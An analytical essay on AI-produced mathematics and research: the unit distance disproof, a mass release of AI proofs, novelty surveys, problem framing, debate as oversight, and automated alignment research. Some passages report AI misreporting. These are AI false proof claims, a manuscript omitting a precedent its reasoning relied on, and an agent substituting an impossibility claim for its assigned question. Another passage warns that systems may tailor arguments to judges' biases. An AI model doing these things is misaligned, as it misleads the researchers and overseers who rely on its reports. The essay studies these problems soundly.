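Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample himself, using fields of limited degree. He thought of letting the degree increase, but found the prospect "very scary" because the approach takes a lot of time and often fails. He thinks AI may have an advantage in being able to explore such approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

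So Tsimerman had the idea but lacked a good enough reason to pursue it. In terms of search, he gave the step a low prior probability. A specialist in combinatorics who knew nothing about towers of fields could not have proposed it. The same proof would therefore require conceptual novelty from that specialist but persistence from Tsimerman.

Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample, and even less surprised when he saw that it generalised Erdős's construction in a natural, though far from trivial, way. He says that finding it required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think that other number fields were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. None of these four conditions is remarkable alone, but if each had an independent one-in-ten chance, to use an invented figure, all four would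 coincide once in 10,000 cases.

Melanie Matchett Wood similarly believes that a group with the commentators' expertise would have found a counterexample a month earlier if it had spent as long looking for one as the commentators spent studying the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble that group. Nobody can test her claim now, and Tsimerman warns that a finished proof always makes its steps look obvious.

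Arul Shankar gives the model more credit, calling the argument very "human" and extremely ingenious, and concludes that current models can have original ideas. He had read OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning, most of which is about finding a counterexample. The model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics until it reached the crucial one, then worked out the proof methodically. It looks like the model searched among ideas and identified a promising one before the proof was complete. Defenders of the view that new ideas come from search need to show that this can happen.

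The other commentators say less about originality. Noga Alon calls the result an outstanding achievement and its use of number theory elegant and clever. Daniel Litt found the solution clever and natural, and calls it a rare case of a short argument settling a famous problem. He says such problems in his own field usually need new theory. Victor Wang points out that sequences of objects of increasing degree have been decisive elsewhere in mathematics, so the proof is a reminder of that idea's power.

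Bloom also asks whether the proof has taught mathematicians something, and answers with "a moderated yes". The proof shows that deep number theory can help with questions about points in a plane, but it doesn't provide the powerful new tools for geometry that a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

### Gowers counts the hints

Timothy Gowers first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting to the idea that mathematicians might soon have nothing left to do, and was relieved the next day to learn that the model had found a counterexample. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he doesn't claim that this is what happened. He also writes that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading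 journal, without hesitation.

He and his colleagues at Cambridge have been looking for a way to make such comparisons exact. Their measure, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", starts from the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the hints take *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the difficulty is something like

2^*k* + *t*.

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. Ten bits of hints give about a thousand possibilities and thirty bits give about a billion.

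To measure hints in bits, Gowers imagines a book that gives common advice short codes. The first hint for the unit distance problem is to look for a counterexample. This could count as one bit, since the only alternative is to look for a proof, but Gowers thinks it should count as more because he had thought about the problem a little and never considered disproving it. If experts had given a counterexample a 5% chance, for instance, learning that one exists would provide log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits.

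The second hint points towards generalising Erdős's construction. The third, suggested by Sawin, is to use fields of increasing degree and primes of limited size. Sawin thought this would help an expert a great deal but probably wouldn't make the rest routine. The full set of hints still seems fairly short to Gowers. He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about distances would need a much longer set, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

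The measure puts novelty and depth on one scale, with most of the novelty in *k* and most of the work in *t*. Its weakness is that its value depends on which experts receive the hints, just as the value of Levin's measure depends on the programming language. Tsimerman, for example, would have needed fewer hints than most experts. Gowers describes the comparison with Guth and Katz as wild speculation, and says he lacks the background in number theory to assess the disproof in detail. Nobody has measured *k* for either proof.

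### Hundreds of proofs in one day

Gowers also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that mathematicians would find hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked. On 6 October 2026, less than five months after the disproof, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an AI model and grouped them into 372 problem families.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, summarised the release four days later:

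| State of the release on 10 October 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Major open problems posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems in the release | 372 |
| Full solutions, according to OpenAI | 63% of the 372 |
| Solutions of special cases only, according to OpenAI | 27% |
| Complete proofs in Lean | 42% |
| Counterexamples | 21% |
| Withdrawn proofs | 3 |
| Proofs that needed repairs | 14 |

The model therefore produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems it attempted. This rate matters for interpreting the successes because Wood had warned that announcements like the one in May omit the cases where AI wrongly claims a proof. The 372 are the problems that suited the model best, and nobody knows in advance which problems will suit it.

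A proof in Lean is much stronger evidence than a proof that only its author has checked. But Lean confirms only that the conclusion follows, so people still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed this for the release as a whole, and none of the manuscripts had been peer reviewed.

Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples. A computer getting lucky with constructions, the possibility that had reassured Gowers in May, could therefore explain only a small part of the release. Most of the results also took little computation. OpenAI put the average at about three hours of its ordinary ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000.

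One exception is a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros from a strip of fixed width, and OpenAI's proof rules out any with a real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure. The accompanying Lean proof has a nine-line statement that uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mismatch between the formal statement and the claimed result.

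Leech and colleagues consider the result unprecedented if true, but give it a low mark for originality, with a question mark. They note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Importance and originality can differ this much because a problem's importance depends on what follows from it. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said one of the release's proofs would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, but his praise does not settle whether the proof contains a new idea.

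### Xie's search for new devices

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked inside the proofs for new ideas. The survey covers 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are prominent. For each family, an AI system read the manuscript, usually picked out up to three candidate devices, traced what each did in the proof, and searched the literature for anything similar. It then assigned one of four grades:

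- **New:** the search found no precedent for the device, even if its parts are classical.
- **New combination:** the parts are established, but joining or applying them in this way appears to be new.
- **Incremental:** the device refines a known technique.
- **Unclear:** the evidence did not support a definite grade.

Many families have mixed grades, so Xie gives no totals. A few examples show the range:

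| Claimed result | Main device | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions | Finite batches of tests on fractions, with no need to define the whole numbers | New |
| Five colours cannot colour the plane so that points one unit apart always differ | A theorem that turns any such colouring into a better-behaved one | New |
| A symmetry structure known as Thompson's group *F* is not "amenable" | A 1983 theorem about maps, applied in an unrelated field | New use, leaning new |
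| Every free group factor, a type of operator algebra, has the same structure | A small correction at each step that adds up along a long word | New combination |
| A fluid under an external force can carry out any computation | A force chosen to fit the desired flow | Incremental |

The proof in the first row is the best candidate for a change of representation. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. To extend this result to fractions, they tried to use equations to define the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody succeeded. OpenAI's proof skips this step. It alternates between searching directly for a whole-number solution and checking finite batches of questions about fractions, and shows that if no solution exists, one of the batches must eventually fail. This resembles the nine-dot puzzle, where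 solvers add a requirement that the problem doesn't contain. However, the proof relies on two other unverified manuscripts from the same release, and it has no Lean version.

Several of the proofs show that something exists without finding it, as Nash's argument does for the winning strategy in Hex. One improves the limit on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices but gives no practical method for multiplying them. Such an argument can reach a result that direct search could not.

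Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces, two frameworks that changed how mathematicians approach large areas of number theory and geometry. Nothing in the survey, then, clearly belongs with new theories on the graded list of novelty. But the survey covers about a tenth of the families, and the model was asked to solve stated problems, where one would not expect a general theory to appear first.

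Nobody has independently validated the grades. The AI reader could mistake an old idea for a new one by missing an earlier paper, or overlook a new idea somewhere in 200 pages. The first error is a risk because the survey found several devices with close precedents that the manuscripts don't cite. For some entries in the second group of families, the AI relied partly on prior knowledge instead of a new search. Xie also did not run any of the Lean proofs.

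Using a proof technique in another proof tests it better than a grade does. Xie took a lemma from a manuscript on the number of logic gates that certain circuits need, and reports using it to extend the result from three-layer circuits to circuits with any fixed number of layers. The full proof is in a separate paper, so this example also still needs to be checked.

### How fast a particle's momentum can double

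One of the surveyed devices, from a manuscript on the relativistic Vlasov–Maxwell equations, needs little technical background. These equations describe a cloud of charged particles moving through the electric and magnetic fields they create. The question is whether a cloud that starts out smooth can break down in a finite time. Earlier work had linked breakdown to momentum, so the proof is meant to show that no particle's momentum can become infinite in a finite time.

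The manuscript bounds the net push on a particle over a short interval, which allows pushes in opposite directions to cancel. An obvious alternative is to bound the force at every instant, but that bound is too weak because it allows for the worst possible push at every moment.

With this better limit, the time a particle needs for its *n*th doubling of momentum is at least *c*/*n*, where *c* is a fixed number. Later doublings can be faster, but the total time for all of them is at least

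*c*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

and this sum grows without limit. If *c* is one second, ten doublings take at least 2.9 seconds, a thousand take at least 7.5 and a million take at least 14.4. The momentum can become enormous, but it can't double infinitely often in a finite time. If the limit had only been 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total would have been 2 seconds, and the argument would have failed.

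The sum is centuries old, and the idea of adding up pushes over time appears in a 2025 paper by Christophe Cheverry and Slim Ibrahim. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning cites that paper six times, but the manuscript doesn't mention it, so a reader who saw only the manuscript could easily have overestimated how much of the argument was new. Xie grades the argument as a combination, with one new part, a method for counting how often particles change direction.

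The device takes a few lines to explain. Most of the work is proving the limit of *c*/*n*, which requires a long series of estimates ending in a comparison with a small margin. The proof therefore needed both a helpful way of describing the problem and a lot of reliable calculation, like much human work in the same field.

### New ideas or long recombination

The case that a proof recombines known ideas is strongest when its parts are easiest to recognise. Applying an established theorem in a new setting is a recurring pattern in Xie's survey, and the unit distance proof also fits it. But Bouton's use of the exclusive-or in Nim had familiar parts too, so recognising the parts of an idea doesn't show that it was easy to think of.

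Some mathematicians think the dispute puts too much weight on solutions. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter that calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, quote the letter as a sign of growing caution about AI-written proofs. The quoted passage makes the point that a proof can solve a problem without giving mathematicians the understanding they wanted from it, but it doesn't claim that the proofs lack new ideas.

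Tao (2026) develops the same point in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He argues that solving a hard problem usually also produced new techniques, trained students and led to better theories in the past, so mathematicians could use the number of solved problems as a rough measure of all this progress. AI may make that measure unreliable by producing correct proofs faster than people can absorb them. He thinks a result counts fully only when mathematicians have also understood it, accepted it and worked it into the field's standard theory.

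He wrote this in August, before the October release, and set aside the question of what AI can do, but he mentions one controlled test, the First Proof project. Mathematicians contributed ten problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online. For seven of them, at least one of four AI systems gave a satisfactory solution. This result is good evidence that the systems can do more than find published answers, although each solution could have used familiar methods.

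Tao also says that AI-written mathematics often explains trivial steps at length but passes quickly over the most interesting ones, or even obscures them. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. Without such signs, experts may need a long time to find out whether a manuscript contains a new idea, so judgements from the first few days after the October release deserve little weight.

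An unfamiliar proof need not contain a new idea either. Li and colleagues asked three models to prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what Euclid had established before each one. They measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of earlier results that both cited by the number that at least one cited. Proofs from different runs of the same model scored about 0.68 against one another, but about 0.37 against the proofs in the standard English translation.

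The models tended to argue from first principles rather than from earlier theorems. About 40% of the citations in Claude Opus 4.6's proofs were to definitions, postulates and other starting points, compared with 13% in the human proofs. For one proposition about ratios, the human proof cites three earlier theorems, while the AI proof works from the definition of proportion, and the two proofs have no citations in common. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

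Some of this gap arises because the models often cited assumptions that the human text leaves unstated. Even where an Opus proof took a different route, an average of 47% of its extra citations were results on which the human proof indirectly depended. The models were often following much the same logic at a more basic level. The study shows that a proof can look quite unlike a human one without containing anything new. It can't show whether AI has new ideas, because proving Euclid's propositions today doesn't require any.

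### What length shows

Two of the manuscripts in the release total 272 pages. They address the Kakeya problem, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction. By contrast, the simplified proof about unit distances takes only a few pages for a reader who knows the background.

A proof's length depends partly on how it is written. Human proofs of Euclid's propositions average 314 words, while the three models' proofs of the same propositions average between 375 and 702. Length also depends on how well the author understands the argument. The model's original proof about unit distances used several primes and had to control how all of them split, but Sawin later noticed that one prime was enough. The first proof found therefore gives only an upper limit on how long a proof has to be, and one good definition can greatly reduce that limit, as with the pigeonhole principle.

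A long correct proof does show that its author can work reliably. Suppose a proof has 10,000 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An author who gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish without a mistake about once in 22,000 attempts. At 99.99%, the author will succeed in about 37% of attempts. To write such proofs regularly, a model has to make very few mistakes or catch most of them. The models in the OMEGA tests of early 2025 often failed on much shorter calculations. If the long proofs of October 2026 hold up, they are strong evidence that AI systems have become much better at carrying out deep arguments.

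Long proofs are weaker evidence about new ideas, since a proof can fill 199 pages by making two known methods work together. A short proof that people missed for eighty years, such as the unit distance proof, seems more likely to contain an idea that was hard to find. But Bloom thinks people missed that proof partly because most who worked on the problem were trying to prove the conjecture, so few had looked for a counterexample.

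## Research and policy work in which the question must be framed

Most of the mathematicians who worked on Erdős's unit distance conjecture expected the wrong answer, but they all knew what would count as an answer, as does a chess player looking for a forced mate. In chess and formal proof, the rules and the question fix the goal, the legal steps and the test for success. A city that wants to do something about traffic, or a company that wants to know whether an AI system is safe to release, has to frame the problem first, which means deciding what goal to aim for, which options to consider and how to recognise success. In research and policy, the solver therefore has to build part of the problem space before searching it, and other people may object to the framing.

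### Tame and wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber called such problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil, and contrasted them with "tame" problems. One of their tame examples was a chess player trying to give checkmate in five moves. The player knows the goal, and anyone who knows the rules can tell whether the player has reached it.

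Rittel and Webber listed ten features of wicked problems. These matter most here:

- Nobody can state the problem completely in advance, because the information a planner needs depends on the solutions the planner has in mind.
- Planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Nothing in the problem tells them that they have finished.
- Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and people with different interests judge them differently.
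- No test is final, because the effects of a plan can continue for years.
- There is no complete list of options.
- Every attempt has consequences. A planner can't build a motorway to see what happens and then take it back, as a chess player can with a move in analysis.

They also argued that the way people explain a problem largely determines how they try to solve it. Someone who blames street crime on a shortage of police will want to spend money on more police, while someone who blames a lack of opportunity will want to spend it on something else.

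Search depth has little to do with whether a problem is tame or wicked. A decision about a single school crossing can be wicked, even though a chess win that takes 549 moves is tame.

### A slow bridge or a missing clinic

Suppose 10,000 people live on the east bank of a river, and the nearest doctors are at a hospital on the west bank. At rush hour the drive there takes 40 minutes. The 4,000 residents without a car go by bus, which takes 15 minutes longer.

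A transport planner might describe the problem as slow traffic. The options are then extra lanes, better-timed traffic lights or a toll, and the measure of success is the length of the drive. A health planner might say that people can't get to a doctor. That suggests a clinic on the east bank, home visits or video appointments, and the measure is the share of residents who live within 30 minutes of a doctor. With invented figures, the two measures favour different plans:

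| | Drive at rush hour | Residents within 30 minutes of a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 40 minutes | 0% |
| Widen the bridge | 28 minutes | 60% |
| Open a clinic on the east bank | 39 minutes | 100% |

A program that searched every lane layout and every timing of the lights would never propose the clinic, just as someone who only places dominoes on the damaged chessboard never arrives at the colour argument. Anyone who follows the colour argument can see that no covering exists, which ends the discussion. But people can still disagree about the bridge after the clinic is proposed, because a commuter could accept every number in the table and want the extra lanes anyway.

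Neither plan needs a new idea either, because both planners already know what clinics and bridges are. A problem can therefore be hard to frame without involving conceptual novelty, since the solver may already have several good representations but no accepted way to choose between them.

### Simon's architect

Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), published the same year, doesn't mention Rittel and Webber, but in substance it argues against their view. Simon argued that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and that a machine needs no new kind of process to go from solving the first to solving the second.

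On his account, a problem is well structured to the extent that it meets certain conditions. A machine could apply a definite test to any proposed solution. A problem space can represent the start, the goal, every state and move the solver might consider, and anything the solver might learn along the way. If the solver acts on the real world, the problem space correctly predicts the effects. All of this takes a practical amount of computation.

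Chess fails the last condition because a player with limited time can't compute the best move over a whole game, though one exists in principle. A program therefore maximises an evaluation function, and the move with the highest score may still lose. The opponent's replies also create positions the player did not foresee, so the player has to keep redefining the problem. Simon concluded that chess is well structured over a single move and ill structured over a game.

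This is compatible with what Rittel and Webber wrote, since their example was mate in five, not a whole game. A player who can search five moves ahead has a definite test, but one who can't must adopt a vaguer goal, such as weakening the king's defences, and hope it helps.

Simon's main example of an ill-structured task was designing a house. The client specifies a few needs and a budget. Thinking about the house reminds the architect of the floor plan and the structure, the structure brings up the heating, and the heating brings up the coldest temperature it must cope with. At any moment the architect is working on a small, fairly well-structured problem, but keeps remembering new requirements and options. Simon thought a program could work the same way if it combined a problem solver with a large memory and a way to recognise when something stored there was relevant.

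He supported this with an account of how the British navy designed battleships. Some fourteen departments helped settle the details, each working on a part it understood. When their requirements clashed, they held conferences to find a compromise, and a board approved the final design.

Simon's account explains well how people make progress on a problem they haven't fully defined, but it is less helpful when the requirement that matters is in nobody's memory, or when no board has the authority to settle a clash. In the bridge example, both planners could remember every relevant fact and still disagree. The psychologist Stephen Reed returned to Simon's claim more than forty years later and still contrasted puzzles with design problems. Puzzles have a definite start and goal joined by legal moves, while in design problems the start, the goal and the states between them are only partly specified.

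Simon also said that the programs of his time lacked a very large memory of information that could change the problem space as they worked. Today's language models have something close to such a memory. If he was right, they should be able to handle many ill-structured tasks. Recent studies of AI research agents offer a partial test of this.

### Four ways to check an answer

Tasks also differ in how people can find out whether an answer is any good:

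| Proposal | What settles it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A move in a chess ending | A tablebase | Nothing about the result, if the table covers the position |
| A formal proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant |
| A concept or definition | Later use | Whether another concept would have been more useful |
| A framing | No agreed test | Which goals and effects should count |

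The first two checks can be quick. Judging a concept by its later use may take decades and is never conclusive, because people who adopt a concept rarely find out what they would have achieved with a different one.

How hard an answer is to check is separate from how new it is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), defines "conceptual research" as work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, because neither experiments nor formal methods can help when the work has to be judged. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it was not conceptual research by this definition because physicists could test its predictions. Choosing between the bridge and the clinic requires no breakthrough, but there is no test of whether the choice is right.

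Tasks at the other extreme, which Carlsmith calls "number-go-up", have a single measurement that shows whether the work has succeeded. AI agents can already do very well at these. In a study on the Alignment Science blog of the AI developer Anthropic, agents looked for ways to make models less deceptive. The people who designed the study had already chosen the score, which was how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the agents closed. The agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

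### Debate and the single line of play

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposes a way to check answers that are too complicated for a person to check in full. Two AI systems argue for different answers in short, alternating statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that system.

The mate in three in an open position shows why this might work. Checking a known solution in full means going through 900 lines. In a debate, one system claims that White can mate in three and chooses White's moves, while the other chooses Black's. The judge watches one line of five plies and only has to recognise checkmate. If Black had a defence in any of the 900 lines, a good opponent would have played it, so checkmate in the line played is evidence that the others also end in mate.

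Irving and his co-authors compared debate with results about games in the theory of computation. With perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class whose hardest problems include deciding who wins from arbitrary Hex positions. Real debaters make mistakes, and if the system playing Black misses the only defence, the judge will accept a mate that doesn't exist, whereas a tablebase would give the correct result.

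The same method can work for a long argument about facts. If one system predicts that the wider bridge will cut the drive to 28 minutes, its opponent can attack the weakest assumption behind that figure, perhaps an estimate of how many new drivers the extra lanes will attract. The judge can then examine this assumption instead of the whole traffic model.

A judge can't settle a dispute about framing by looking something up. Suppose the systems agree on every figure in the table, but one argues that drivers' time matters most and the other argues that access to a doctor does. They share no standard for what counts as success, so the judge has to choose between them, and a judge with different priorities may choose differently.

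Debate could still improve the choice. The system arguing for the clinic has a strong incentive to mention the 4,000 people without a car, and a judge who had forgotten them may reconsider. This works if one of the systems identifies the omission and the judge then recognises that it matters.

Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they split the evaluation into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate the research. He expects less difficulty when experts evaluate work at the level of the best human researchers, and his own plan requires only this at first.

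The systems may also miss the same things. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related point that uncertainties in AI-written research are correlated, because the studies share assumptions and methods and the agents that produce them share weights. If two debaters each had an independent 10% chance of overlooking an important framing, both would overlook it 1% of the time, but two copies of one model could both overlook it almost 10% of the time.

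### Research ideas before and after the experiment

In most AI-assisted science, people still do much of the framing. King notes that people usually specify a predictive model's problem, inputs, outputs and measure of success. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes newer systems that do so much of the remaining work that the scientist's role can shrink to setting the objective, writing prompts and supervising.

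An AI system has more freedom when it proposes a research idea, but somebody then has to judge the idea. In an earlier study, experts rated ideas from a language-model system as more novel and more promising than ideas from human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether those ratings held up when people carried out the ideas.

They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen, such as making language models less biased or better at coding. Nineteen ideas came from human experts and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores,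 out of 10, were:

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant when each project counts once, so the result doesn't establish that they were better in the end. Counting every review separately makes the lead significant on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, though not on novelty, but four or five reviews of the same paper are hardly independent.

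Poor execution probably doesn't explain the drop. Reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality, although people working on AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on them. The way the system picked its ideas may partly explain it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the system generated 4,000 starting ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. A tournament judged on written proposals is likely to favour ideas that look good on paper.

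Si and colleagues found that experts' scores for ideas before execution were mostly weakly correlated with the scores after execution. Among the AI ideas, proposals rated more exciting tended to produce papers rated less exciting. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems, though the difficulty of judging an untested idea is less likely to have changed.

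Researchers could at least test these ideas by experiment. After a hundred hours of work, a reviewer could see whether a method had improved the results. Nobody can test a framing in the same way, because judging the result as good or bad still requires some measure.

### Two research questions and six days

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents whole research questions, taken from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. Each agent received the central question of one paper and had to write its own paper in answer. The original paper's researchers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

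One question was about the personas language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own computation, and further credits for experiments.

The graders rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, which most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. The agents did not fail for lack of a starting idea, since their opening hypotheses were reasonable and, according to the graders, resembled the graders' own early approaches.

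The agents had trouble deciding what would count as an answer. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, on the basis of small tests, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, in effect replacing the question with one that its failures seemed to answer. One grader called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap".

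The agents could also ask other AI systems for reviews. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but this doesn't show that it could recognise good work, since it never saw a good paper. It identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but it listed serious flaws beside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Framing includes knowing which criticisms are reasons to start again, and the agents were bad at this. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a related weakness in AI-written reviews, which concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do.

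Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent couldn't just report that it had made no progress. A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent used its whole budget in just over two days, while the others had used less than half of theirs. Models released since then may do better.

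Expert review is an unreliable measure. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent a set of papers to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. The graders in the shadow evaluation were confident, so these two rejections were probably not borderline. But the study's co-authors disagree about what went wrong, with some seeing a lack of creativity and others poor judgement or a habit of sticking to early conclusions.

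### Judging research on AI alignment

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes every kind of work in Carlsmith's classification. Some of it can be scored, and much of it resembles ordinary experimental science. The conceptual part includes identifying new ways AI could become dangerous and arguing that a particular system is safe enough to use. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* explains why experiments can't replace such arguments. Developers can't put an advanced system in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal about the real case.

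Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research. Philosophers, for example, have long disagreed about the same questions, although they agree more about which papers are good. If the people judging an AI system's work can't tell good arguments from bad ones, the system may learn to produce arguments that suit their biases.

He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve how people judge the rest. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether debate helps people who had missed them. They could ask AI systems to forecast events that happened after their training data ended. They could also build simulated societies, in which the effects of a policy would be known.

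These experiments would be useful, but most of them fix the framing in advance. A planted mistake is a bad step in an argument whose question everyone accepts, and the designers of a simulated society have to decide which outcomes to record. A closer test would leave a consideration out of the framing. Researchers could give people a transport plan for the east bank that never mentions residents without cars, and see whether debate between AI systems brings up those residents. That would measure whether debate can recover a consideration the researchers already know about, but not how often everyone, including the researchers, has missed one.

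## The argument for transfer, premise by premise

Experiments with mazes and chess puzzles matter to overseers only if the results carry over to tasks like proving a new theorem or deciding what to build on the east bank of a river. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Models trained on shallow positions succeed on deeper ones.
2. They succeed because they learned a procedure that they can repeat or extend.
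3. Harder research and policy tasks are hard because they need more of a procedure that solvers already use on easy ones.
4. Correct labels on easy cases fix what counts as correct on hard ones.

The conclusion is that training on easy research and policy tasks will also produce models that succeed on harder ones.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that training on easy research tasks teaches a model to do research about as reliably as training on small mazes teaches a model to solve mazes. Statisticians and philosophers study such assumptions as questions of external validity, the extent to which a result from one setting holds in another.

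### Do models succeed at greater depth?

On mazes they clearly can, since networks trained on 9-by-9 mazes also solved most of the 201-by-201 ones.

Language models have done worse. In the most systematic test, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, researchers rated the questions in six benchmarks by how thousands of language models had answered them. They used item response theory, a standard method in educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In their version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

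1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

A model therefore has a 50% chance on a question that matches its ability and about a 12% chance on one that is two units harder.

The researchers divided each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring groups and less as the gap in difficulty widened, and some models scored lower than they had before training. Burns and colleagues found a similar result with the hardest chess puzzles.

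But these questions differ in more than depth. The ratings measure how often models fail, which need not depend on the length of the solution. On a set of school word problems, questions with more reasoning steps tended to have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.49. On the MATH competition problems, the correlation was −0.08. So the results show that easy-to-hard training often fails, but they don't show whether it fails when only depth changes. The premise is well supported for tasks like mazes, where a harder case is just a bigger one and the model can compute for longer, but it is doubtful elsewhere.

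### What did the training teach?

The maze networks seem to have learned a procedure, since they recovered when experimenters swapped in internal numbers from another maze.

A model that has learned a procedure in one form can still fail to apply it in another. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* tested this with planning problems. Suppose someone has to boil eggs for 10 minutes, chop vegetables for 5, and then mix everything for 2. The vegetables can be chopped while the eggs boil, so the shortest possible time is 12 minutes, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. The researchers wrote each problem in plain language, as a graph, and as computer code, then trained models of one to eight billion parameters on one form and tested them on all three.

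Most models improved a lot on the form of the task they were trained on. Training on graphs or code did not reliably help with plain language, although the same method solves all three forms. The researchers conclude that the training often taught patterns specific to one form.

Some of the learning did carry over, however. A small model that trained for 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on plain language solved 78.2% of the plain-language problems, compared with 69.8% for the same model after 80 steps on plain language alone. The graphs had apparently taught it something that it could use only after practice with the new form. (The opposite order gave 43.1%, perhaps because the graph training overwrote some of what the model had learned before.)

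Success on deeper problems is therefore decent evidence that a model has learned something it can extend, but weaker evidence that it would recognise the same problem in another form. An overseer would need both, since research questions rarely have the same format as the training problems.

### Two meanings of "procedure"

A lot of hard research consists of long chains of familiar steps. Simon's architect designs a house by solving one small, fairly well-structured problem after another. The AI agents that wrote papers for Kirgis and colleagues ran hundreds of experiments without help, and some of the long proofs released in October 2026 seem to combine known methods. A model that gets better at long chains of familiar steps should get better at this work.

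A system that can search more won't necessarily get better at a task that requires an idea it lacks. Such a task is insight-limited, which means by definition that more of the present procedure helps little. For example, testing more fractions doesn't solve the de Moivre equation, and trying more lane layouts doesn't lead to the idea of a clinic.

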